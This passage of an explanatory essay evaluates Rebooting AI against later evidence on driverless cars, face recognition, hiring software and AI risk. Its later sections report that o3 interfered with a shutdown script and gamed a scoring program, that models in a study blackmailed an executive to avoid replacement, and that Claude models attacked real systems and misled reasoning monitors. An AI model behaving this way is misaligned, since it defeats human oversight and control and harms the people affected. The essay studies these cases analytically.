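A company has an obvious interest in such figures, but outsiders have reached similar conclusions. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, read 736 crash reports from several companies and picked out the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless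 miles between 2021 and 2024, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The advantage was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, it did slightly worse than people.

The institute's study, *Rise of the machines*, also separates two kinds of rear-end crash. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often, a figure that depends less on Waymo's driving.

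People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, but in the known cases the cars don't appear to have caused the crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that it was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August 2026. Police said another car struck the man first.

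Waymo has passed 240 million miles, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash, if fatal crashes are counted regardless of blame, as Waymo counts other crashes. If it left out crashes that were not its fault, it would have to do the same for human drivers, whose rate would also fall. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

### Construction zones and school buses

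Marcus suggested that a driverless car might cope with highways but make bad decisions on a crowded city street in a snowstorm. Waymo's main trouble in 2026 was on the highways. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the order to cars that drove through construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". One car had also tried to pass police who were holding back traffic.

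Waymo then stopped all freeway driving. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its thirteen areas and that the halt was its second of the year. Fortune reported that, according to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops.

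None of this contradicts the 82 per cent figure, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. But it shows that a good record in one setting guarantees little in another. Quartz (2026) reports a similar reservation from analysts, who point out that the cars in Waymo's data drove only on city roads the company had already mapped.

School buses have been another weak point. American drivers must stop for a bus that is letting children on or off. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to correct a fault after several of its cars in Austin had failed to do so. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car again passed a bus whose stop arms were out. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that before passing the bus, the car had sent a prompt to a human assistant in Novi, Michigan, who answered "No". Six vehicles in all passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

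The assistant was there to back up the software, but in this case made things worse. The failures also look like the ones Marcus and Davis predicted. A car can detect every cone in a construction zone and still not work out that the road is closed, and better cameras or LIDAR won't help. The software needs to represent what the cones are for, or at least to have learned from enough examples how to respond to them.

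However, a car does not seem to need much of this understanding to be safer than human drivers on city streets. People cause many crashes by speeding, drinking or looking at their phones, and software does none of these. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child. Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14. The car could brake quickly without understanding how children behave, although a person who did understand might have been driving more slowly outside a school.

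Waymo's record is better evidence for the book's engineering advice than for its claims about understanding. The company combines several kinds of sensor, restricts where its cars go, keeps people available to help and reviews each software release before using it. Its neural networks are also much better than those of 2019. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributes, because no company has run the same fleet without one of them.

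### Tesla and LIDAR

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, by contrast insisted for years that its cars would not need LIDAR, a position Marcus and Davis found "both risky and surprising". In their *New York Times* article, they also noted that Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, kept crashing into stopped vehicles. Their *Bibliography for Rebooting AI* lists a Forbes report of one that hit a parked police car in Laguna Beach.

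Autopilot steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. IIHS warns that monitoring the system is itself tiring and that many drivers trust such systems too much. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. A few months later, American regulators reported at least thirteen fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a part.

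Those crashes are better evidence of driver inattention than of the limits of cameras. In October 2024, the regulators opened a more relevant investigation, into Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving. It followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Cameras work poorly in these conditions. LIDAR supplies its own light, so glare affects it less, though fog and dust still interfere with it.

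Four crashes can't show how Tesla's system compares with Waymo's, nor can a later count without the number of miles driven. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. But as of July 2026, according to IIHS, Waymo was the only company that disclosed how far its cars had gone without a driver. Tesla publishes figures for its customers' cars, which have a person ready to take over. Marcus and Davis's advice about LIDAR was sound engineering, but the companies' public records are not good enough to show how much difference it makes.

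### Twenty-eight members of Congress

Marcus and Davis's *Times* article also describes a test of Amazon's face-recognition program, Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union ran it in July 2018, comparing photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. The program matched 28 members to someone who had been arrested, and every match was wrong.

Marcus and Davis do not mention Amazon's objection to the ACLU's test. Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the user chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. The ACLU used the default of 80 per cent, but Amazon said that police should use 99 per cent. Amazon repeated the test at 99 per cent with a collection of more than 850,000 faces and reported no false matches.

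Amazon's reply is reasonable but incomplete. A higher threshold also makes the program miss more genuine matches, and Amazon did not say how many. If Amazon knew the default setting was unsafe, it could have changed it. It also did not make police follow its advice, and a sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition said in 2019 that it did not set a threshold at all.

The test also shows why small gains in accuracy matter even when accuracy is already high. Comparing 535 faces with 25,000 others takes more than 13 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members had one false match, Rekognition was right in about 99.9998 per cent of those comparisons, yet it still wrongly linked one member in nineteen to a crime.

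Amazon stopped selling the program to American police in June 2020, for a year at first and then indefinitely. In November 2018 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, had reported that the best face recognition programs failed to find the right person in 0.2 per cent of searches, down from 4 per cent in 2014. It credited deep networks for the improvement, so in this case greater use of deep learning did make machines more reliable.

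People still misused the results. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after a face-recognition program picked out his old driving-licence photograph. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face-recognition match alone. That rule is a kind of redundancy because it requires other evidence, and it works however accurate the program is.

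### Amazon's hiring program

Amazon's recruitment software is a stronger example of a problem with learning from data. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had trained it on ten years of job applications, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down applications that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those from graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers corrected those faults but could not be sure that the program wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and the company disbanded the team. Amazon said its recruiters never used the program to evaluate candidates.

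Marcus gave Rutt an imaginary example of how this happens. A program trained on data about the orchestras of 1910 might mark down any applicant who had danced ballet, because none of the musicians in those orchestras had. It would not take into account that orchestras had excluded women, or that they hired many more once they began holding auditions behind a screen. A good economist would consider this history, and Marcus thinks a program must understand it too, because otherwise engineers will keep fixing one bias at a time while others go unnoticed.

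He is right that the remedy depends on knowing where the data came from, but the program's designers can supply that knowledge. They can remove names, test the program on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and refuse to use it if the scores differ. A better grasp of language doesn't guarantee fairness either. Human recruiters understand what they read in a CV, and they still discriminate. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington used three language models to rank more than 500 real CVs under different names. The models preferred names associated with white people in 85 per cent of the tests and names associated with women in 11 per cent.

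### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Three years later, Marcus told The Economist that no radiologist had lost a job to a machine. He explained that radiologists also read patients' histories and reason about how these fit the images, which machines could not yet do reliably.

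His prediction for the next decade was "not so much", and the evidence from radiology has supported it so far. Deena Mousa, writing in *Works in Progress* in September 2025, reported that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. By then regulators had approved more than 700 AI programs for radiology.

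Marcus's explanation accounts for only part of this. Language models have become much better at reading and reasoning since 2019, but hospitals still want radiologists. Mousa points to insurers' and regulators' reluctance to let a program work alone, and to radiologists' other duties. In one study, radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. Faster readings may also encourage doctors to order more scans.

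In 2018 John Zech and colleagues tested a network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did worse on images from a hospital that had not supplied any of its training data. Networks could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99 per cent of the time. Knowing the hospital helps a network guess who has pneumonia if one hospital has sicker patients, but it doesn't help at hospitals outside the training data. Marcus and Davis would attribute this unreliability to a lack of understanding. It would also give an engineer a reason to test the program in every hospital that plans to use it.

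### What the law requires

Marcus and Davis wanted laws and industry standards to require good engineering. In 2019, Marcus complained that driverless-car companies could release "essentially anything they like" and face lawsuits only afterwards. He agreed with Missy Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University, that the technology should be treated as cautiously as a new drug until it matured.

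Waymo cites the opposite argument, from a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND modelled the effects of releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers, and found that this would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. The two positions can be reconciled, because RAND's argument applies only if the cars are safer than human drivers, which someone has to establish first.

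American law does not make this easy. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so regulators can't calculate a crash rate for any company that keeps its mileage private. IIHS considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion. California is stricter because companies need a state permit, which the state can restrict, as it did in November 2026.

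The rules for the book's other examples are patchy. Companies bring most radiology programs to market in the United States by showing that each is similar to an approved device, which is much less demanding than a drug trial. Since 2023, employers in New York City who use software to screen applicants have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to what Marcus and Davis proposed. For high-risk uses, including hiring and many medical devices, it requires developers to manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. These obligations were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by more than a year. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a numerical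 minimum.

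## Would a machine that understands us be safe?

Marcus and Davis expected that machines with more understanding would make fewer mistakes like those Waymo's cars made in construction zones. In their *New York Times* article, they made the much stronger claim that understanding would also remove the grounds for the most extreme fear about AI, that a superintelligent machine might wipe out humanity.

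### The paper-clip machine

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made that fear widely known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he argued that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons.

In his best-known example, someone gives a machine the goal of making paper clips. The machine is far better than people at planning, engineering and persuasion. It could make more paper clips with more metal, energy and factories, so it tries to get them. It also prevents anyone from switching it off, because it would then make fewer. People use resources and might interfere, and their bodies are made of usable material, so the machine eventually turns them and the rest of the world into paper clips.

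Bostrom's example, in which the machine is neither malicious nor stupid, assumes that resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so machines with very different goals would all try to secure them. It also assumes that a machine can be brilliant at pursuing a goal, however foolish the goal is.

Asking for less doesn't obviously help. A machine told to make exactly one million paper clips might make them and then use up the universe's resources checking its count. In another version, the machine is trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis and takes over the galaxy for its computing power. Nothing like this happened when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude produced their Lean proof of that hypothesis, but this is only weak evidence against Bostrom, because Claude is not the all-conquering planner he had in mind.

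### The authors' answer

Marcus and Davis replied that such fears come largely from extrapolating from "today's mindless A.I. systems". A system that can calculate only statistical correlations, they wrote, "can't conceptualize harm". They argued that a system that knew about time, space and causality could follow more general instructions, such as the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

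Their argument can be set out like this:

1. The paper-clip machine destroys people because it has no concept of harm.
2. It has no concept of harm because, like the AI of 2019, it works only with statistical correlations.
3. A machine that grasped time, space and causality could have a concept of harm.
4. Engineers could program a machine with that concept to obey a rule against harming people.
5. A machine that obeyed the rule would not turn people into paper clips.

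Therefore, the worry about paper clips will go away once machines have a rich understanding of the world.

Premises 1 and 2 misdescribe Bostrom's machine. To take over the world, it would have to predict what people will do, including how they will try to stop it. It could hardly do that without knowing that people die if it takes away their food and air. It destroys them because its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

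Bostrom had also considered a machine that understands its instructions perfectly well. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines one that is told to make people happy and does so by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The machine may know that its programmers did not mean this. But its goal is to make people happy as its code defines happiness, not to do what the programmers meant.

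Marcus used almost the opposite argument in an interview with Big Think. He said a machine clever enough to chase people down for their metal would already have a lot of common sense. He added two more requirements, a basic law against harming people and "some basic values", and predicted that nobody would build such a resourceful machine before all of this was in place. This is a better answer than the one in the *Times*, because it doesn't treat the machine as mindless. But it depends on engineers installing the values in time, and common sense alone doesn't guarantee that.

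### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Davis (2014) had worked out much of the case five years before the article, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book. He calls the book's opening chapters the best survey he had seen of how superhuman intelligence might come about, but he is much less impressed by what Bostrom expects to happen next.

Davis's first complaint is that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing. Memory and processing speed are quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, or how to measure intelligence across species. Bostrom points out that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis agrees, but he denies that a machine must therefore cross the smaller gap quickly, because scientists know less about what made Einstein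 exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares.

Davis also doubts that more intelligence brings proportionately more power. A modest increase in brain size gave humans control of the planet, but the much larger increases earlier in evolution did not. Bostrom expected the relation of a superintelligence to people to be like that of people to mice. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far bigger brain but does not rule over mice.

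The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied a few months later in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015). MIRI pointed out that Bostrom never called intelligence infinite or a superintelligence omnipotent. He had presented his equations as illustrations and said that one could describe a machine's abilities with many numbers instead of one. People don't need unlimited power to have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees.

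MIRI thought the argument for rapid progress worked better without the word "intelligence", and quoted a version by the philosopher David Chalmers. If people can build systems that program better than people do, they may be able to build still better programmers, and so on. If programming ability goes together with other kinds of reasoning, those will improve too. Coding agents have since made the first step of this argument much easier to believe. It remains uncertain whether each improvement would make the next one easier, and whether skill at programming would bring skill at politics or war.

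Davis and MIRI disagreed most clearly about speed. Davis wrote that running faster only saves time, because a machine a tenth as fast can do the same things if people wait ten times as long. That is true of arithmetic, but in a contest such as chess, a player who gets ten hours for every hour of the opponent's has a large advantage, even if the two are equally clever.

MIRI took an extreme case from Bostrom, who thought it was physically possible to think a million times faster than a human brain. A community of machine scientists working at that speed would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, 2,700 years in a day and 250,000 years in three months.

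These figures measure thinking rather than results. MIRI acknowledged that a scientist who needs a particle accelerator has to wait for somebody to build it, however fast the scientist thinks. Growing bacteria, testing drugs and winning elections also involve waiting. Mathematics has no such delays, so the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are a poor guide to how fast a machine could gain power over factories or armies.

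Davis is right that great intelligence doesn't automatically bring great power, and his elephant example is a useful reminder of that. But Bostrom's case for precautions requires only a serious possibility that it would, and nothing in the review rules that out.

### What would the admirable dead say?

Even a very powerful machine would be harmless if it behaved well. Bostrom thought it would be extremely difficult to give a computer a moral sense, because programmers would have to define moral terms in the machine's own language, down to the contents of its memory. Davis thought this sounded like arguments from the 1960s that computers could never be intelligent because they only manipulate registers. Bostrom had also illustrated the difficulty of programming ethics by comparing it with computer vision, without noticing that he was assuming somebody would solve computer vision.

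Davis considered understanding ordinary human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine would need this understanding to follow stories. It would also need it to manipulate people, as Bostrom expected a superintelligence to do, because someone who seems completely amoral is bad at winning trust. If a machine could understand human morality, Davis found it "hard to see what is the technical difficulty" in making the machine follow it.

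He proposed a test in which people would choose admirable people who are now dead, and the machine would learn about them from their biographies. Its instruction would be "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." They have to be dead because a machine might change the opinions of living people to suit itself.

So if the paper-clip machine considered melting down a city's railway, it would have to work out what, say, Florence Nightingale and Abraham Lincoln would have thought. They never wrote about paper-clip machines, but their views aren't hard to guess. Davis wanted the test to be a minimum standard that would stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving people, not a guide to everyday decisions or a contribution to moral philosophy.

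Bostrom hoped that a superintelligence might discover a better morality than ours. Davis thought this unnecessary and dangerous. Such a machine might conclude, as the King of Brobdingnag does in *Gulliver's Travels*, that human beings are odious vermin, and then replace them with something worthier. Davis wrote that he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself.

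Much depends on who is in the collection. Many of the people Europeans admired in 1700 saw nothing seriously wrong with slavery, so a panel of them might approve one of the two things Davis most wanted to prevent. He could choose abolitionists instead, but he would then be relying on the moral judgement of whoever did the choosing.

MIRI found the idea of using dead people's views interesting, and noted that Bostrom had also wanted to fix a machine's values to people's preferences at a particular time. Its objection was about how to install the test. If programmers write it into the machine before the machine understands much, they must themselves define "admirable", "disapprove" and even a person's "preferences", and may get the definitions wrong. If they wait until the machine can interpret those words, it will already be powerful, and they will need some other reason to trust its interpretation.

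MIRI argued that vision differs from ethics because engineers can easily tell whether a program is getting better at it. A robot that can't see will bump into the furniture, but one with poor ethics may do its job very well. People also disagree about what the right moral answers are.

Davis was largely right that machines would pick up an understanding of ethics. Language models can discuss whether a lie was kind or a contract unfair, and they learned to do this from text, along with their other abilities, without anyone having to define kindness in code. But MIRI's main reply was that a machine could understand human morality "without thereby becoming moral", much as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them.

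### The off switch

Davis would switch the machine off if its morals failed. He thinks every machine should have an accessible off switch, and any machine that might try to preserve itself should have one it can't block. Engineers could hide a device inside a robot that cuts off the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. Since people build the robot, they can make sure it can't reach the device and probably can't discover how it works.

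He also wants ordinary, well-understood programs to control power grids and nuclear weapons, and he would never write a program that treats all the world's resources as available for one task. These are sensible precautions, and they would have stopped the paper-clip machine early.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested a much weaker kind of switch. It gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of simple mathematical problems and warned that a program would shut down the computer partway through. The instructions told the model to allow this, but in 7 runs out of 100 it interfered with the shutdown program. The result doesn't refute Davis's proposal, because he had asked for a switch beyond the machine's reach and this one was a file that o3 could edit. It does support his view that engineers shouldn't rely on the machine's consent.

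An off switch also helps only if somebody knows when to use it. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, but only by searching the records after the tests had finished. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Any of the staff could presumably have stopped the runs, but nobody knew there was a reason to. The problem would be worse with a superintelligence, because a machine with the talent for manipulation that Davis discusses could persuade people that everything was fine. It might also have already copied itself to a computer that the switch doesn't control.

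Davis acknowledged that his precautions could fail and that a foolish or malicious person might build a superintelligence that has no moral sense and controls its own off switch. He therefore did not object to restrictions that would "halt AI research far short of human intelligence", modelled on the guidelines that biologists adopted for recombinant DNA at Asilomar in 1975. He added that such restrictions need not affect any research for the foreseeable future.

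This is a surprising concession from someone who thought Bostrom's fears were exaggerated, and it is far stricter than anything in the *Times* article. Davis later acted in the same spirit when he and Marcus signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models, according to Aaronson's *If AI scaling is to be shut down*.

### From understanding to obeying

Most of the disagreement is about premise 4, that engineers could program a machine with a concept of harm to obey a rule against causing harm. A person who understands the tax laws may pay the correct amount, or may evade tax and use that understanding to avoid getting caught. Both require knowing what counts as evasion. Similarly, knowing that a plan would hurt people affects what a machine does only if something in the machine makes it reject such plans.

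Marcus and Davis had a possible answer in the kind of machine they wanted. A hybrid with explicit symbols can follow a program in the ordinary sense, a set of rules written by people. One part of the machine proposes plans, another predicts their consequences, and a rule written by people discards every plan predicted to hurt someone, so nobody has to rely on the machine caring. Marcus seems to have thought of machines this way in 2019, when he told The Economist that "they do what they do because they follow the programs that guide them". In a trained neural network, by contrast, people write the training procedure but not the rules by which the finished network decides.

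That design is more promising than telling a language model to be good, but its safety depends on how accurate its predictions are. Suppose the machine considers a million plans for making paper clips, and 10,000 of them would hurt somebody. Its checker catches 99.9 per cent of the harmful plans, which leaves ten. If the machine chose at random from the remaining plans, it would pick a harmful one about once in a hundred thousand times. But it chooses the plan that makes the most paper clips, and harmful plans may well be the most productive because they aren't limited by the need to avoid harm. The machine could then easily choose one of the ten. The more plans it searches, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that its checker misses.

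Asimov's law also forbids allowing harm through inaction, which raises a further problem. People constantly come to harm from cars, alcohol and one another, so a machine that followed the law strictly might end up running their lives. Asimov explored this himself in his story "The Evitable Conflict", in which machines that control the world's economy quietly take charge of humanity for its own protection.

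To make premise 4 work, Marcus and Davis would need to add a method for turning a machine's knowledge of harm into a limit on its actions. The limit would have to take priority over the machine's task and survive any changes the machine made to itself. They would also need a way to check all this before the machine was powerful enough for a mistake to be irreversible.

Marcus saw part of this gap. He told The Economist that governments would eventually have to require some innate values, so that a household robot would "recognise the value of human life before it leaves the factory". A robot could recognise that value and still not act on it, but Marcus was at least asking for something besides common sense. He didn't explain how an engineer would build such values in.

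### Models that know the rule and break it

When Davis wrote his review, nobody could test whether a machine that understood moral rules would obey them, because no machine understood them well enough to break them knowingly. Researchers have since tested this many times.

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described how some of them had cheated on programming tasks. One model, o3, was asked to make a program run faster. It found the right answer in the scoring program's memory, returned it, and interfered with the timing. It had understood the request. When METR asked it ten times whether the user had wanted this, it answered no every time.

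The same month, Anthropic published a study of sixteen leading models in invented office scenarios. In one, a model that handled a company's email read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair, and some wrote beforehand that blackmail was unethical. The scenario was contrived and left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. The researchers then added direct instructions similar to Asimov's law, including one not to jeopardise human safety and one not to use personal affairs as leverage. These reduced blackmail from 96 per cent of runs to 37 per cent but did not eliminate it.

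The most serious evidence comes from security exercises that went wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but they had been given one by mistake.

Anthropic first thought the models attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. After a longer investigation, it blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

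The evidence of bias in the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, is quite persuasive. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic gave individual pieces of what it had seen to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the exercise, and the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So the model could judge the evidence correctly, but did so less often when the correct judgement would have meant stopping. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

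Anthropic also describes a simpler case from a business exercise, in which a different model, Claude Fable 5, called price-fixing unethical and later found reasons to do it.

Understanding did sometimes make a difference. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. This is weak support for Marcus and Davis, because the model usually kept going when Anthropic reran the exercise from earlier points.

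Marcus and Davis could say that none of these models has the rich understanding they had in mind. A model that mistakes the real internet for a copy has misunderstood something. But o3 correctly explained what its user wanted, and some of the blackmailing models said that blackmail was wrong. If Marcus and Davis answered that nobody who truly understands a rule breaks it, the claim that understanding makes machines safe would be true by definition, and engineers would learn nothing from it. To make the claim informative, they would need a test of understanding that a badly behaved machine could pass.

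Premise 4 is therefore false for today's systems if it means that a machine that understands a rule will reliably obey it. It may still be true in the weaker sense that engineers can train machines to obey more often. In Anthropic's re-creation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic found that more training aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning. However, it warns that before doing harm the newer models always said, this time correctly, that they were in a simulation.

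The incidents resemble the paper-clip story in that a model pursued its assigned task and treated other people's property as a means to it. At one stage it looked for money to pay for something it needed. But Anthropic was able to investigate, which Bostrom's machine would have prevented, and found no goals beyond the task, no attempt to hide the evidence and no cooperation between copies.

It is harder to say whether a superintelligence would be safer. It might see through a misleading test and recognise harm more accurately, as Marcus and Davis hoped, but it might also be better at justifying what it was going to do anyway. Anthropic found a small example of this danger when it tested new monitoring programs that read a model's reasoning. The programs would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning led them, too, to treat the systems as simulated.

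### Robots that build robots

*Rebooting AI* is more cautious than the *Times* article. In the extract printed in *The Economist*, Marcus and Davis want researchers to stay well away from systems that could "spiral out of control". They would allow research on robots that design and build other robots only with extreme care and close supervision. They compare these robots to invasive species, whose numbers grow exponentially when nothing stops them. If each robot built one more every month, one robot would become more than four thousand within a year and about seventeen million within two.

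They also warn that robots able to alter and improve themselves in unknown ways would expose people to "unknown danger", and that nobody can predict where full self-awareness in robots would lead. They see few risks in the AI of 2019 but think it foolish to assume that people could handle anything they might invent.

This fits badly with the promise of machines so rich in understanding that people "need not fear their operation". A machine that understood the world well enough to be a good household robot might also understand how to improve itself. Marcus and Davis do not say why its understanding would keep it safe as it improved itself. MIRI raised this problem in 2015, when it said that Davis's safeguards would also have to remain stable in machines that modify themselves.

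### Marcus on catastrophe, 2013 to 2026

Marcus took the danger seriously well before the book. In a *New Yorker* article of October 2013, reproduced by the Oxford Martin School, he wrote that chess computers had shown no interest in acquiring resources, but that once machines could improve themselves, the risk that they would outwit people "cannot simply be dismissed". He told PBS that nobody had proof that machines would stay under control, and he wanted early investment in safety. Marcus (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, put the existential threat many decades away. The *Times* article of 2019 is the most reassuring of these statements. After ChatGPT he signed the 2023 pause letter, explaining in *The Open Letter Controversy* that language models were not close to general intelligence but could still do great damage to society. He did not sign a later, shorter statement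 about extinction, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat ‘overblown’ says AI sage Marcus* quotes him as "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now". In July 2025 he raised his estimate of that risk to about 3 per cent in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. He still called the paper-clip scenario contrived, and was more worried about Elon Musk, whom he considered reckless, having a fleet of badly controlled robots.

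His estimate is low by industry standards. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent and Musk at up to 20. None of these numbers comes from a calculation that anyone could check. A former Anthropic employee said on television that humanity might not survive another five years. Marcus replied in September 2026, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), that machines were not trying to take over and that nobody had convincingly explained how they would kill everyone. He also blamed a decade of such warnings for making AI companies richer and more powerful.

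A month later, he called for a temporary recall of some of those companies' products. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* argued that the current agents "simply cannot be trusted" and that the government should order the recall, as it would for a car with defective brakes. This demand didn't depend on whether the agents had the common sense he had called for in 2019.

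## How did reviewers and researchers receive the book?

Before *Rebooting AI* came out, Marcus and Davis posted ten endorsements on its website, all from people "who have actually read the book". Three of the endorsers worked in AI: the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The other seven included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the linguist Noam Chomsky, the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov and the magician Penn Jillette.

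Such praise is poor evidence of what a field thinks, because authors and publishers ask people who are likely to be friendly and don't print refusals. Among the endorsers, Pinker had been Marcus's mentor, and Brooks had just co-founded Robust.AI with him. None of the ten had become known for work in deep learning, the technique the book criticises most.

Even the three AI researchers mostly praised the book's diagnosis of AI's problems. Brooks called the book an antidote to hype, and Etzioni singled out common sense and trust as grand challenges. Only Domingos, whose own research had long combined logic with machine learning, wrote that readers would learn how to get to real AI.

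### Reviews

Reviewers generally liked how clearly the book explained what AI could not do. Prospect judged Marcus and Davis "perfectly positioned" to bring some realism to a field prone to exaggeration. Its review also covered Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence*, which likewise stresses the gap between narrow skills and general intelligence. The Journal of Petroleum Technology, a magazine for oil and gas engineers, reposted the opening of the review. Forbes included *Rebooting AI* in a list of seven must-read books about AI, according to the note on Marcus in Noema. Michael McLaughlin of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, summarised the argument without evaluating it.

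In The University Bookman, Meverel called the book "clear and brilliantly argued" but thought Marcus and Davis too hopeful. He wrote that they criticise AI "as concerned friends", whereas he doubted that anyone could build a mind out of explicit facts. He worried less about thinking machines than about people who think like machines, and he wanted people to stop calling algorithms "artificial intelligence".

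The most critical review came from Kyunghyun Cho, a deep-learning researcher who had helped develop the methods behind modern machine translation and who knew both Marcus and Davis. He wrote *a short note on “Rebooting AI” by Marcus & Davis* to balance the praise from Chomsky, Pinker and Kasparov. He admitted that he had only skimmed the book on a flight. He found it well written but "relatively light", for two reasons.

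Cho first criticized the book's evidence. He wrote that machine-learning researchers had discovered most of the failures themselves and were trying to fix them, although the book gave a different impression. Marcus and Davis had found the rest by trying out products. Cho found some of these examples refreshing, but he was uneasy about basing a scientific argument on a few hand-picked cases.

He also saw no verified, or even verifiable, way to "reboot" AI in the book. He wanted a proof or a demonstration but kept finding phrases such as "seems to" and "will need to". The computer scientist Yejin Choi had recently shown him her work on learning common sense from language, which had done more than the book to convince him that common sense mattered.

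Cho was largely right about the evidence. Jia and Liang's misleading sentences and Lake and Baroni's "jump" experiment came from researchers in the field and were better controlled than the tests in the book's chapter on reading. This matters little to a general reader who has only seen the headlines, and Cho said he would recommend the book to his parents. But he didn't think AI researchers needed to read it, which was a serious problem for Marcus and Davis because they had told InfoQ they wanted to change the direction of research.

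Cho preferred the later part of the book, on trust and the dangers of AI. He wondered whether researchers in AI safety and ethics would find that part too light as well.

### Whose common sense?

Scholars outside computer science also responded. Trujillo's 2023 reply drew on phenomenology, the philosophical tradition of Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty. The sociologist Harry Collins came across the book as he was finishing a paper on AI's critics and added a postscript about it.

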